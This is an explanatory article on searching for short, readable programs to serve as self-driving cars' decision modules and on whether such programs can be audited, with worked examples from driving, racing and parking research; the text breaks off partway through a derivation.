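# Neural program synthesis for driving decisions, and whether the resulting programs can be audited

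## The decision module and the idea of searching for its program

A self-driving car's software turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. The decision module is the part that chooses what the car should do next, such as slow down behind a van, wait at a junction or move to the left lane. For most of the field's history, engineers either wrote this module by hand or trained a neural network to do the job. In a smaller line of research, an algorithm assembles the module as a short program. The algorithm is given an objective, such as "drive like these recorded drivers", and a domain-specific language, which is a small programming language whose operations all concern driving.

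Much of the appeal of synthesizing a short program is that a regulator or accident investigator can then read it line by line, which nobody can do with the weights of a large network. An audit is an outsider's examination of what the system will do, why, and on what evidence its developer considers it safe. It is harder to say whether reading the program amounts to that, because the program is only one part of the car's software and an algorithm chose it.

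### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical architecture as a chain. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, supply raw data. A localisation layer compares the data with a map to work out where the car is. Perception finds and labels the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction extrapolates their movements over the next several seconds. Planning computes a path for the car, and control turns it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

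That list has no separate entry for decisions, because many engineers count them as part of planning. In *Neuro-Symbolic Program Search for Autonomous Driving Decision Module Design*, Sun, Sun and colleagues separate them, dividing the chain into perception, decision, planning and control. Their decision module receives the scene as numbers, which give points along the car's own lane and the coordinates, velocities and accelerations of the six nearest vehicles within 70 metres. It returns a target speed and a target waypoint, a point on the road ahead to aim for. The planner and controller work out the steering angle and throttle.

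A decision program can be short only because this interface is narrow. The program starts from facts such as "the car ahead is 30 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second" rather than from millions of pixels.

### Rules, networks, and one network for everything

The oldest way to build a decision module is to write its rules by hand. Engineers often arrange the rules as a finite state machine, which lists the situations the car can be in, such as following a lane or waiting at a junction, and the conditions for switching between them. Stanford's car used one in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government contest for driverless cars in mock city traffic. Any programmer can trace such a machine through a given scene and find the condition that made the car stop.

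Rule-based state machines become harder to manage as they grow. Ten states allow 90 transitions between them, thirty allow 870, and each new rule can interact with the old ones. Sun and colleagues call a complete rule-based machine infeasible, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe engineers who may spend years adding rules for rare situations that human drivers handle by intuition. Some decisions are also hard to write as rules. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, gives the example of a small puddle in a talk reported in Chinese by 天天值得买 (2026) in *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解*. Whether the car should drive through the puddle or briefly cross the centre line to avoid it depends on the puddle, the oncoming traffic and the road surface, and no traffic code settles it. At an earlier conference, Elluswamy said, "Codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo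 and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

A developer can instead keep the pipeline and replace only the rules with a neural network, which takes the same description of the scene and returns the same kind of decision. Such networks usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, because "drive safely and comfortably" is hard to write as a formula. The inputs and outputs still have names, so an engineer can log that the gap was 30 metres and the target speed 12 metres per second, but the weights that connect them contain no explicit rule. The pipeline's old weakness also remains, because each module has its own training goal and an error in an early module affects the later ones.

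End-to-end learning addresses that weakness by training everything together. The network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration, and during training the error in the output flows back through every layer. As of 2016 this worked only in fairly simple highway scenes. Larger networks and data from large fleets changed that, and in 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. In a talk, Elluswamy calculated the size of the input from seven cameras, 36 frames a second, five million pixels a frame and thirty seconds of history. Cut into patches of five by five pixels, this comes to about 1.5 billion patches, which Elluswamy rounds up to two billion. From these the network produces two values, the next steering and the next acceleration.

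"End-to-end" can also refer to how a system is trained, whatever its architecture, and this second sense causes confusion. Understanding AI quotes Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo as saying, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." The architecture matters more to an auditor because it determines whether the system contains any intermediate values that a person could inspect.

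### Program synthesis as a fourth way

Program synthesis automatically constructs a program from a statement of what the program should do. It requires a language to write in, an objective that separates good programs from bad ones, and a search through the programs the language allows. In driving, the language provides primitives, or basic values and operations such as velocity, acceleration or a test of distance, and ways to combine them, such as if-then-else.

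An invented rule for following another car illustrates what the search has to find. In the rule, `gap` is the distance to the car ahead in metres, and speeds are in metres per second.

```
if gap < 1.5 * speed:       target_speed = 0.8 * lead_speed
else if gap < 3.0 * speed:  target_speed = lead_speed
else:                       target_speed = speed_limit
```

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car drops back when the gap is under 30 metres, matches the car ahead between 30 and 60, and otherwise drives at the speed limit. The program's structure is its choice of quantities and operations and the way they connect. Here, it compares the gap with the speed twice, in this order, and each comparison leads to its own target. The parameters are the numbers 1.5, 3.0 and 0.8. Raising 1.5 to 2.0 changes a parameter, and the car then starts to drop back at 40 metres. Swapping the first two lines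 changes the structure, and the instruction to drop back would never run, because any gap shorter than 1.5 times the speed is also shorter than 3.0 times the speed. An engineer chooses both the structure and the parameters of a hand-written module, whereas in a searched program the algorithm chooses the structure and usually the parameters too. Neuro-Symbolic Program Search, the method of Sun and colleagues, fits distance thresholds that engineers had tuned by hand.

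The idea of searching for a program is older than self-driving cars. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of deriving a circuit from a mathematical statement of its task, and in 1980 Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger published a framework in which a proof that a suitable output exists also yields a program that computes it. In a textbook example, the specification describes a function of two numbers, x and y, whose result is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The synthesiser returns "if x ≤ y then y, else x". In many later tools, a generator proposes a program that works on the inputs collected so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which it fails. Each failure goes back to the generator until the verifier can prove that the program meets the specification on every input.

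Nobody has a specification of that kind for good driving. There are recordings of people doing it. Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Neurosymbolic Programming*, describe the resulting generalisation of synthesis, in which the objective can be a loss measured on data, as in ordinary machine learning, with or without hard logical constraints. For imitation from N recorded scenes the problem is to find the structure s and parameters θ that minimise

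$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(P_{s,\theta}(x_i),\, a_i\big)$$

where x_i is a recorded scene, a_i is what the demonstrator did in it, P is the program, and ℓ measures how far the program's decision lies from the demonstrator's. The word "neurosymbolic" covers programs that contain neural parts, and also purely symbolic programs that a neural method helped to find. Researchers tried early versions in the 1990s. Some compiled hand-written rules into a neural network and refined it on data, and others extracted rules or state machines from trained networks. Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that the practical impact was limited, and credit the revival to larger datasets, more computing power and better search methods.

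Search is still the step that takes the most computation. A language with 20 operations allows more than 25 billion sequences of eight operations, and each candidate has its own parameters to fit.

When developers synthesise a program from demonstrations instead of a logical specification, auditors also lose the proof that the program meets its specification. They have only the program's score on those demonstrations, unless the developers imposed constraints as well.

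### What an audit would have to establish

People who call such programs auditable may mean that a person can read them, that someone can prove properties of them, or that their origin and inputs are accounted for. A program can meet one of these standards but not another.

The most obvious advantage of a program is that people can read it. According to Chaudhuri in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, interpreting such a model means reading its code step by step and knowing what the language's primitives mean. His example comes from animal research, where a search produced a short program that labels video of two mice as "sniffing" or not. Roughly, it labels the mice as sniffing if they are close together, and otherwise only if their accelerations differ little. Its accuracy was 0.87, slightly below a neural network's 0.89. However, this English summary leaves out nine fitted numbers that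 determine what "close" and "little" mean. A summary of a driving program also leaves out details of its exact behaviour, and collisions can depend on those details.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. The three-line rule above looks sensible but has a fault. At a standstill `speed` is zero, so both thresholds are zero, and a car waiting one metre behind another falls through to the last line and gets the speed limit as its target. A careful reader might catch this, but a verification tool would return the standstill as a counterexample when checking whether a gap under two metres always yields a target no faster than the car ahead. Adding a fixed five metres to both thresholds repairs the rule, and the property then holds for every input. Such tools work well on programs that are small or that split into separately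 checkable pieces. Chaudhuri notes that neural networks are neither small nor separable in this way, which is why their verification has so far scaled only to fairly small models.

A car running the repaired rule, with its proof, could still hit a stationary lorry. If perception missed the lorry, `gap` would hold the distance to some vehicle further on, and the program would correctly return the speed limit. The proof covers only the numbers that reach the program. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, lists possible causes of an error at a traffic light: the system did not detect the signal, misread its colour, mispredicted another driver, or made a wrong decision with good information. Only the last is a fault in the decision module. An auditor would also want to know how the program was produced, which the finished code does not show: whose driving the search imitated, on which roads,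 why it settled on 1.5 and not 1.9, and what other programs scored nearly as well.

### Simulators and production cars

Published results for driving programs found by search come mainly from simulators. Sun and colleagues worked in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and took the scene description directly from the simulation, so their program did not rely on a perception network. This is a reasonable way to study decisions in isolation, but it does not address the lorry problem. In *NeuroStrata*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a complete driving system of symbolic and partly symbolic parts, with proofs for the upper layers. Their early results cover video interpretation but not driving. They also doubt that synthesised programs can replace every neural component, and find existing domain-specific languages too rigid for combining several kinds of sensor.

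Companies with cars on the road have mostly moved towards fewer, larger networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model (trained with Google's Gemini) for odd scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder that generates the car's trajectory from both outputs. These parts exchange some readable data, such as objects and a graph of the road, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that driving is not a task "where you can just enumerate a set of variables". If he is right, that is a serious objection to searched programs, because a domain-specific language enumerates its variables before the search begins.

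Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against using a single network from pixels to steering because its decisions are hard to understand. It describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so it is probably not a plain list of rules that an auditor could read.

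Tesla uses one network that also produces readable outputs, including objects, traffic signals, lane boundaries, and a plain-language reason for the decision. These help with debugging. But the network predicts them alongside the action, so a correct list of objects does not establish that the action depended on the list.

Driver-assistance systems, in which a human must keep watching the road, vary in design in a similar way. In the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end driving network with a parallel "classical safety stack". In January 2026 it announced US availability by the end of the year. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that the carmaker Rivian is also building on end-to-end training. Aurora's published design, from 2024 or earlier, is the most explicit about rules. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes one stage that proposes many possible behaviours and another that ranks them.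 Aurora also relies on what it calls invariants, which are clear requirements of the traffic code that every driver must obey.

None of these accounts describes a decision module produced by program search. Several of the companies keep a smaller component that checks or constrains a large network. That component works with speeds, distances and traffic law, which researchers also use to build driving languages. If programs found by search ever reach production cars, this component looks like an easier place to start than the main driving network.

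## A language of driving operations

A program search can combine only the quantities and operations in its language, so the designers of a driving language settle much of the car's behaviour before any search begins. They must choose, for example, how much driving knowledge to pack into a single operation. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye argue that a car should plan in terms of goals such as "follow the car in front of you". They point out that driving instructors talk this way, and do not tell a pupil to drive 13.7 metres at the current speed and then accelerate at 0.8 m/s². In their design, the car has at most 10,000 trajectories to compare, however far ahead it plans.

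Sun and colleagues took a similar view. Some operations in their language stand for whole driving situations, such as being too close to the car ahead. Two other groups built languages from smaller pieces, one for racing and one for leaving a parking space. The languages differ a good deal in the rules they can express.

### Inputs, outputs and twelve cells

The language of Sun and colleagues has four kinds of input: Waypoint, Velocity, Acceleration and Bounding Box, which is a box around a vehicle that marks its position and size. The inputs describe the six vehicles within 70 metres and the car's own lane. The spacing between the lane's waypoints grows exponentially with distance from the car, so the program has a finer description of the road just ahead. The simulator could also supply the car's pose (its position and heading on the map), but Sun and colleagues left this out because it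 is global information. As a result, no program in the language can contain a rule about one particular junction.

Every program starts with the operation `Filter`, which processes the raw inputs, and ends with `Query`, which returns a target velocity and the index of a target waypoint. Between them is a chain of twelve cells. Each cell holds one of twelve operations and passes its result to the next cell. The search chooses the operation for each cell, which gives 12¹², or about 8.9 trillion, possible sequences, not counting different choices of numerical values.

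Sun and colleagues name only five of their twelve operations in the paper: the numerical operations `Intersect` and `Union`, and the logical operations `DecelerationPhase`, `FollowUpPhase` and `CatchUpPhase`. They leave the definitions to a supplement, which the conference page lists as a separate file, and their project page does not reproduce the list. Someone with only the paper therefore cannot work out which programs the search could have returned. Sun and colleagues give no argument for their claim that the operations are a complete set for autonomous driving, enough for most scenarios, and they tested only four scenarios.

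### A right turn, line by line

The paper illustrates the language with a program for turning right at a junction. Lightly tidied, it reads:

```
    Vel, Accel, BBox, Waypoint = Filter(input)
(1) MinVelocity > 0 and DistanceIntersection < d0  ->  ApproachingIntersection
(2) ApproachingIntersection and CurrentLane = Right  ->  DecelerationPhase
(3) target_velocity, target_waypoint_index =
        Query(Vel, Accel, BBox, Waypoint, DecelerationPhase)
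```

The opening line separates the input into the four kinds of data. Under line 1, the car is approaching an intersection if it is moving and the intersection is closer than a threshold `d0`, for which the paper gives no value. Sun and colleagues add in their explanation that the car is heading towards the intersection, but the condition doesn't test direction. A car that has just left the junction would also satisfy it, unless `DistanceIntersection` counts only junctions ahead. The program's text doesn't show whether it does, because that depends on how the primitive is defined.

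Line 2 puts the car in the Deceleration Phase if it is approaching an intersection in the right-hand lane. This line makes the program look like a rule for turning right, but it does not mention turning, so a car going straight in the same lane would also slow down. The turn has to come from the target waypoint, which `Query` selects in line 3.

`Query` also selects the speed. It takes the four kinds of data and the current phase, but the paper does not explain how it converts them into a speed. A reader can therefore follow why the car slows down but cannot tell whether it slows to 30 km/h or to 10. `MinVelocity`, `DistanceIntersection` and `CurrentLane` are not among the four inputs, so some earlier step must compute them. The example is readable in that its names are English words, but a reader needs their definitions to predict what the car will do.

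### Three phases and two coefficients

In the right-turn program, the car's position on the road determines the phase. Elsewhere in the paper, the three phases describe the car's relation to another vehicle, based on the distance between them and on their velocities and accelerations. As the names suggest, the car slows in the Deceleration Phase, keeps pace in the Follow-up Phase and closes the gap in the Catch-up Phase.

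The minimal safety distance coefficient separates deceleration from following, and the maximal safety distance coefficient separates following from catching up. Sun and colleagues tuned these coefficients by hand to 1.5 and 2.0 in the rule-based program they used for comparison. Their search, which adjusts the coefficients together with the program's structure, produced 1.87 and 2.16, a change they describe as within the reasonable range.

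Its effect on the road depends on the distance that the coefficients multiply, which the paper does not define. The rule-based program follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, so the RSS safe distance is a natural candidate. The example below assumes that distance for illustration.

RSS turns five common-sense rules of driving into mathematics, beginning with "do not hit someone from behind". For two cars travelling in the same direction, the safe distance covers a specific bad case. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time, and then it brakes at least gently until it stops. The shortest gap that still avoids a collision is

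$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{gentle}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{hard}}} \right]_+$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a_accel is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, a_gentle is the least braking it then applies, and a_hard is the greatest braking of the front car. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

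Suppose the car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) behind another at 10 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s, and it needs another 32 metres to stop. The front car stops within 6.25 metres. The safe distance is 7.75 + 32 − 6.25 = 33.5 metres, and the coefficients turn it into these boundaries:

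| Coefficients | Decelerate below | Follow between | Catch up above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned, 1.5 and 2.0 | 50.3 m | 50.3 and 67.0 m | 67.0 m |
| Searched, 1.87 and 2.16 | 62.6 m | 62.6 and 72.4 m | 72.4 m |

At a gap of 60 metres, the car with the hand-tuned coefficients follows and the car with the searched coefficients decelerates. Both are safe under RSS, since 60 metres is almost twice the safe distance, so the searched version is only being more cautious. It also follows over a narrower range of gaps, 9.7 metres wide instead of 16.8, so small changes in the gap would move it between phases more often.

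The upper boundary of 72.4 metres is beyond the 70 metres that the program receives data about, so in this scene the searched program could never be in the Catch-up Phase with respect to a car it has data on. At higher speeds the lower boundary is out of range as well. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the safe distance is 40.4 metres and the searched program decelerates below 75.5 metres, which includes every car in its input. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), close to the top speed of 35 km/h in the paper's test of different speeds, the boundaries are 26 and 31 metres, both within range. Someone reading 1.87 in the finished program would have no reason to suspect a problem at higher speeds without also knowing the range of the input.

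The assumptions inside the safe distance can matter more than the coefficients. If gentle braking means 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance in the original example falls to 22.8 metres and the searched program decelerates only below 42.7 metres. That moves the boundary by 20 metres, whereas the search moved it by 12. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss the same sensitivity for hard braking. Their proof that the rear car will not hit the front car no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit. But assuming unlimited braking would force the rear car to treat every car ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. They conclude that regulators should set these values, possibly with different ones for ice and snow. If a language builds such a formula into a primitive, whoever writes the primitive chooses the values, and the search does not change them.

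### A racing language built from controllers

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) designed a language for programs that drive laps in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The programs set acceleration and steering directly, without a separate planner and controller. The language has no terms for phases or manoeuvres. Its basic data are histories, one sequence of readings for each of 29 sensors.

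Two operations read these histories. `peek(h, -1)` returns the latest reading of sensor `h`, and `peek(h, -2)` returns the one before. `fold` combines a run of readings into one number, here by adding the five most recent. Verma and colleagues use these operations to build PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controllers, which are standard in engineering for holding a quantity at a target. The controller adds three terms, which depend on how far the latest reading is from the target, how large the error has been over the recent past, and how fast the reading is changing.

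The programs have to fit a template, which Verma and colleagues call a sketch. In words and simple arithmetic, it is:

```
P          = target - latest reading
I          = sum of (target - reading) over the last five readings
D          = previous reading - latest reading
controller = c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
condition  = c0 + weighted sum of the latest sensor readings > 0,
             or several such conditions joined by "and" / "or"
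program    = controller, or: if condition then program else program
```

The last line refers to itself, so one if-then-else can contain another, and Verma and colleagues allowed up to five levels. For the Aalborg track their search returned this program for acceleration:

```
if 0.001 - peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0 and 0.001 + peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0
then 3.97*peek(0.44 - RPM, -1) + 0.01*fold(+, 0.44 - RPM)
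     + 48.79*(peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
else 3.97*peek(0.40 - RPM, -1) + 0.01*fold(+, 0.40 - RPM)
     + 48.79*(peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
```

`TrackPos` is the car's position relative to the centre line, and `RPM` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The program doesn't use the other 27 sensors. Its two tests together check whether the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, which takes two inequalities because the template has no absolute value. The two branches differ only in the target engine speed, which is 0.44 if the car is that close to the line and 0.40 otherwise.

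The three numbers in front of the terms are harder to interpret. The summary "aim for 0.44" is correct, but it can give the wrong prediction for the next action. Suppose the car is on the centre line and its last five engine speeds were 0.36, 0.37, 0.38, 0.39 and 0.40. The program eases off, even though the engine is still below its target of 0.44. The proportional term gives 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.159 and the integral term adds 0.003, but the derivative term subtracts 48.79 × 0.01 = 0.488 because the engine speed has just risen by 0.01. The result is −0.33. If the engine had held steady at 0.40, the result would have been +0.16.

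Whether this template can express a rule for ordinary traffic depends on which quantities the designer chose to compute beforehand. Given sensors for the gap and the car's own speed, it could express a test such as "the gap is less than 1.5 times the speed", because that is a weighted sum of two readings. But it could not express the natural response, which is to drive at 0.8 times the speed of the car ahead, because each controller's target has to be a constant. A designer could get round this by supplying a sensor that reports the car's own speed minus 0.8 times the other car's speed, which the controller would then hold at zero.

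The safe distance from RSS is even harder to express because it contains the squares of both speeds, and a weighted sum of speeds can approximate a square only over a limited range. Nested conditions could join several such approximations, but the program would be longer and contain more numbers.

### A parking language with memory

A car leaving a tight parking space drives forward until it nearly touches the car in front, reverses until it nearly touches the car behind, and repeats this until it can clear the space. Along the way, it may be in the same position and at the same angle twice, once moving forward and once reversing, and the right action is different each time. A program that uses only the current position, angle and gaps has to output the same action both times, so it cannot carry out the manoeuvre.

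In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) object that earlier searched programs, including those of Verma and colleagues, are stateless. `peek` and `fold` can use a short history of readings, but the conditions in the racing template use only the latest ones. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) also classes the racing programs as stateless decision trees, which are nested if-then-else tests.

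Inala and colleagues therefore search for finite state machines, the form in which engineers have long written driving rules by hand. Each state, or mode, has its own action, and the program remembers which mode it is in. A condition for switching modes compares one observed quantity with a number, and in general the language can join several comparisons with "and" or "or". For parking, single comparisons and constant actions were enough:

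```
mode 1: speed  2.4, steering  0.35   (forward and left)
        front gap <= 0.31  ->  mode 2
        x <= -1.13         ->  mode 3
mode 2: speed -2.0, steering -0.09   (backward and right)
        rear gap <= 0.33   ->  mode 1
mode 3: speed  1.6, steering -0.35   (forward and right)
        angle <= 1.58      ->  end
```

The car alternates between modes 1 and 2 as often as the space requires. Once its sideways position `x` shows that it is clear, it moves to mode 3 and straightens up until it is parallel to the lane, at an angle of about 90 degrees (1.58 radians). The program does not specify the number of repetitions. Inala and colleagues trained it on spaces in which the parked cars were 12 to 13.5 metres apart and tested it on spaces of 11 to 12 metres, where the car needs more manoeuvres.

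The listing does not specify what happens if two conditions hold at once, for instance if the car in mode 1 is both close to the car in front and clear of the space. In this language, the condition that holds by the larger margin takes priority. This rule is part of the language's definition, so an auditor who had only the listing would have to guess it.

A program in this grammar can keep track of its current mode, but it lacks much of the arithmetic in the racing language. It cannot compare a gap with a speed, because each comparison is between one quantity and a fixed number. In the parking version, it also cannot slow the car gradually, because each mode has one constant speed. For some other tasks, such as flying a simulated quadcopter through obstacles, Inala and colleagues used a richer grammar in which the action can vary in proportion to an observation.

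These programs are also limited in size, as hand-written state machines are. Inala and colleagues say their method is for problems that need few modes. None of their test problems needed more than four, and they expect the number of possible transition structures to grow exponentially beyond that. Urban driving would probably need far more than four modes.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) shows that the parking problem does not strictly require a state machine. An ordinary decision tree can produce the same loop if it receives the program's last action as an input. For example, it can keep reversing if the last action was to reverse and the rear gap is still large. Because one extra input can replace the state machine's modes, it is hard to judge what a language can express from its grammar alone.

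### Rules that no search can find

RSS provides a convenient way to check the inputs of a driving language. One of its rules is to be careful in areas with limited visibility. For example, a driver passing a parked van slows down because a child might step out from behind it. The input used by Sun and colleagues lists vehicles and points on the lane but does not describe the space hidden behind the van. The language may contain an operation that slows the car near any stationary vehicle, but it cannot distinguish a van that blocks the view from one that does not unless another input carries that information. More demonstrations would not help, because a search given a thousand recordings of careful drivers passing vans could only relate their caution to quantities in its input, perhaps the van's speed or distance, and might return a rule that fits the recordings for the wrong reason.

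The choice of outputs also limits what the car can do. The waypoints describe the car's current lane, so if the waypoint index in `Query` refers to that list, as its name suggests, no arrangement of the twelve cells can send the car into the next lane to overtake. Programs in this language cannot handle Elluswamy's puddle, because the language has no way to represent the puddle or to aim the car across the centre line.

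Verma and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a broader language, and the search failed. They let it use the full language underneath their template, which has general arithmetic operators and many more ways to combine readings. In twelve hours, the search found no program that could complete a lap on either of two tracks, though with the template it succeeded on both. Narrowing the template by removing if-then-else slowed the laps modestly. The average lap on the easier track took 61.60 seconds instead of 61.56, and on Aalborg the change added about six seconds to a lap of two minutes and 39 seconds.

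Designers can also make a language more capable by adding larger primitives instead of more general ones. The parking program has separately fitted thresholds for the front gap (0.31) and the rear gap (0.33), which seem to express a single idea. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest adding a test for whether the car is close to an object. The search could reuse this test for both gaps and might then need less data. The program would also be easier to read, with `close(front)` in place of a number, but a reader who wanted the number would have to look inside the definition of `close`. `DecelerationPhase` is a larger primitive of this kind, which combines a distance formula, a coefficient and perhaps several assumptions about braking.

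Restricting a language can also be a safety measure. Verma and colleagues list the exclusion of undesirable programs among the advantages of their approach. If no program in a language can command more than a certain speed, nobody has to check each program for speeding. The guarantee covers every program the search might return, including later versions trained on new data, whereas reading one program tells an auditor only about that program. But it requires a full definition of every operation. The racing template fits in a few lines, and anyone can check what it rules out. Sun and colleagues' paper does not name seven of the operations in its language, so a similar check would have to start by identifying them.

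## Searching for a program by gradient descent

An algorithm still has to choose among the programs that the language allows. The twelve cells used by Sun and colleagues allow 8.9 trillion sequences, and trying them all at one per second would take about 280,000 years. Their method, Neuro-Symbolic Program Search, instead uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each adjustable number rose slightly, then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

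Gradient descent works for a parameter such as 1.5, which can rise to 1.51, but not for the choice between `FollowUpPhase` and `CatchUpPhase`, since no operation lies halfway between them. Sun and colleagues therefore use it to adjust the probability of choosing each operation, a technique they took from research on the automatic design of neural networks.

An unrelated method has the same abbreviation and almost the same name. In *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis*, Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to write small text-editing programs from examples. One such program turns "Michael Johnson" into "Johnson, M."

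### A probability for every operation

Each cell has twelve probabilities, one per operation, so the search over trillions of structures comes down to adjusting 144 probabilities and the parameters inside the operations. To build a program, the algorithm draws one operation for each cell. It writes the draw as a one-hot vector Z, a list with a 1 for the chosen operation and a 0 for each of the others. If x is the cell's input and O^k is the k-th candidate operation, the cell's output is

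$$y = Z^{\top} O(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{12} Z^k\, O^k(x)$$

Eleven of the twelve terms are zero, so only the chosen operation has to run. The algorithm then looks for the values of α and θ that minimise the average loss of the programs it might draw:

$$\min_{\alpha,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim p_\alpha(Z)}\big[L_\theta(Z)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters inside the operations, including the two safety distance coefficients, and α stands for the operations' scores. Usually, the softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

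For θ, the gradient comes from ordinary backpropagation through the program just drawn. For α, Sun and colleagues use the formula that Hu, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *DSNAS*, derived for image-recognition networks:

$$\nabla_\alpha\, \mathbb{E}[L] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim p_\alpha}\big[\,C\;\nabla_\alpha \log p_\alpha(Z)\,\big], \qquad C = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,y$$

The term ∇ log p is the direction that makes the drawn operation more likely. The value C estimates how much that operation's output added to the loss, and is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the output. If C is positive, gradient descent makes the operation less likely. To compute C, the algorithm multiplies each drawn operation's output by a dummy 1, which changes nothing, and takes the derivative of the loss with respect to that 1. The backward pass used to update θ also produces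 this derivative.

### One update in numbers

Take a cell with only three candidates, each of which returns a target speed. (The operations and numbers here are invented.) The algorithm draws "follow", which returns 1.2 times the speed of the car ahead. That car is travelling at 10 m/s, so the output is 12 m/s. Suppose the loss rises by 0.05 for each extra metre per second, because the human driver went slower. The cost is then 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. With a step size of 0.5, the update is:

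| | Decelerate | Follow (drawn) | Catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Gradient of log p | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Multiplied by the cost | −0.30 | +0.42 | −0.12 |
| Change in score α | +0.15 | −0.21 | +0.06 |
| Probability after | 0.560 | 0.235 | 0.205 |

The gradient of log p is 1 minus the operation's probability for the drawn operation, and the negative of the operation's probability for each of the other two. "Follow" loses probability, and most of it goes to "decelerate" because that was already the most likely choice.

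The coefficient 1.2 changes in the same pass. Raising it by one would add 10 m/s to the output, so the slope of the loss with respect to the coefficient is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and a step size of 0.1 lowers the coefficient to 1.15. The next time the algorithm draws "follow" in this scene, the target speed will be 11.5 m/s. The parameters of the other two operations do not change, because those operations did not run.

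The cost formula is exact, on average, only if the loss is a linear function of the operation's output. Suppose the human chose 10 m/s, the loss is the squared difference from that speed, and three equally likely operations return 8, 10 and 12 m/s. The second operation matches the human's choice, but the costs come to −32, 0 and 48, so the update raises the probability of the operation that returns 8 the most. Fitting the parameters at the same time may reduce this error, because it also moves the 8 and the 12 towards 10. Hu, Xie and colleagues describe their estimate as "low-biased" and support this with good results on images, but Sun and colleagues do not check it for driving operations, whose outputs are speeds, distances and phases.

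A second weakness is that the algorithm keeps separate probabilities for each cell. It cannot record, for example, that an operation in cell 5 is useful only after a particular operation in cell 4. It can only raise each operation's probability when both occur in the same draw, which at the start happens in one draw in 144. Sun and colleagues trained for 500 iterations. Their published algorithm draws one program per iteration, so unless the implementation draws more, the search tried at most 500 of the 8.9 trillion structures.

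Separate probabilities also make it hard to know when the search has finished. If the best operation in each of the twelve cells has a probability of 0.9, the chance of drawing all twelve is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent. Hu, Xie and colleagues found that the probabilities in such searches do not settle completely, so they added a rule that fixes a cell's operation once that operation's score leads all the others by a set margin. The algorithm in Sun and colleagues' paper has no such rule, and no step for choosing the final program from the probabilities.

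### Mixing the operations instead of drawing one

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) popularised an alternative for neural networks that needs no random draws. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains that the method runs all the candidate operations in each layer and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest weights and deletes the rest.

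The Gumbel-softmax relaxation combines mixing with random draws. Its starting point is a way to draw operation k with probability π_k by adding random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and taking the largest sum. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out the steps:

$$g_k = -\log(-\log u_k), \qquad \text{choice} = \arg\max_k\,(\log \pi_k + g_k)$$

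where each u_k is a random number between 0 and 1. Taking the largest has no useful derivative, so the relaxation replaces it with a softmax at a temperature τ:

$$\tilde Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log \pi + g}{\tau}\right)$$

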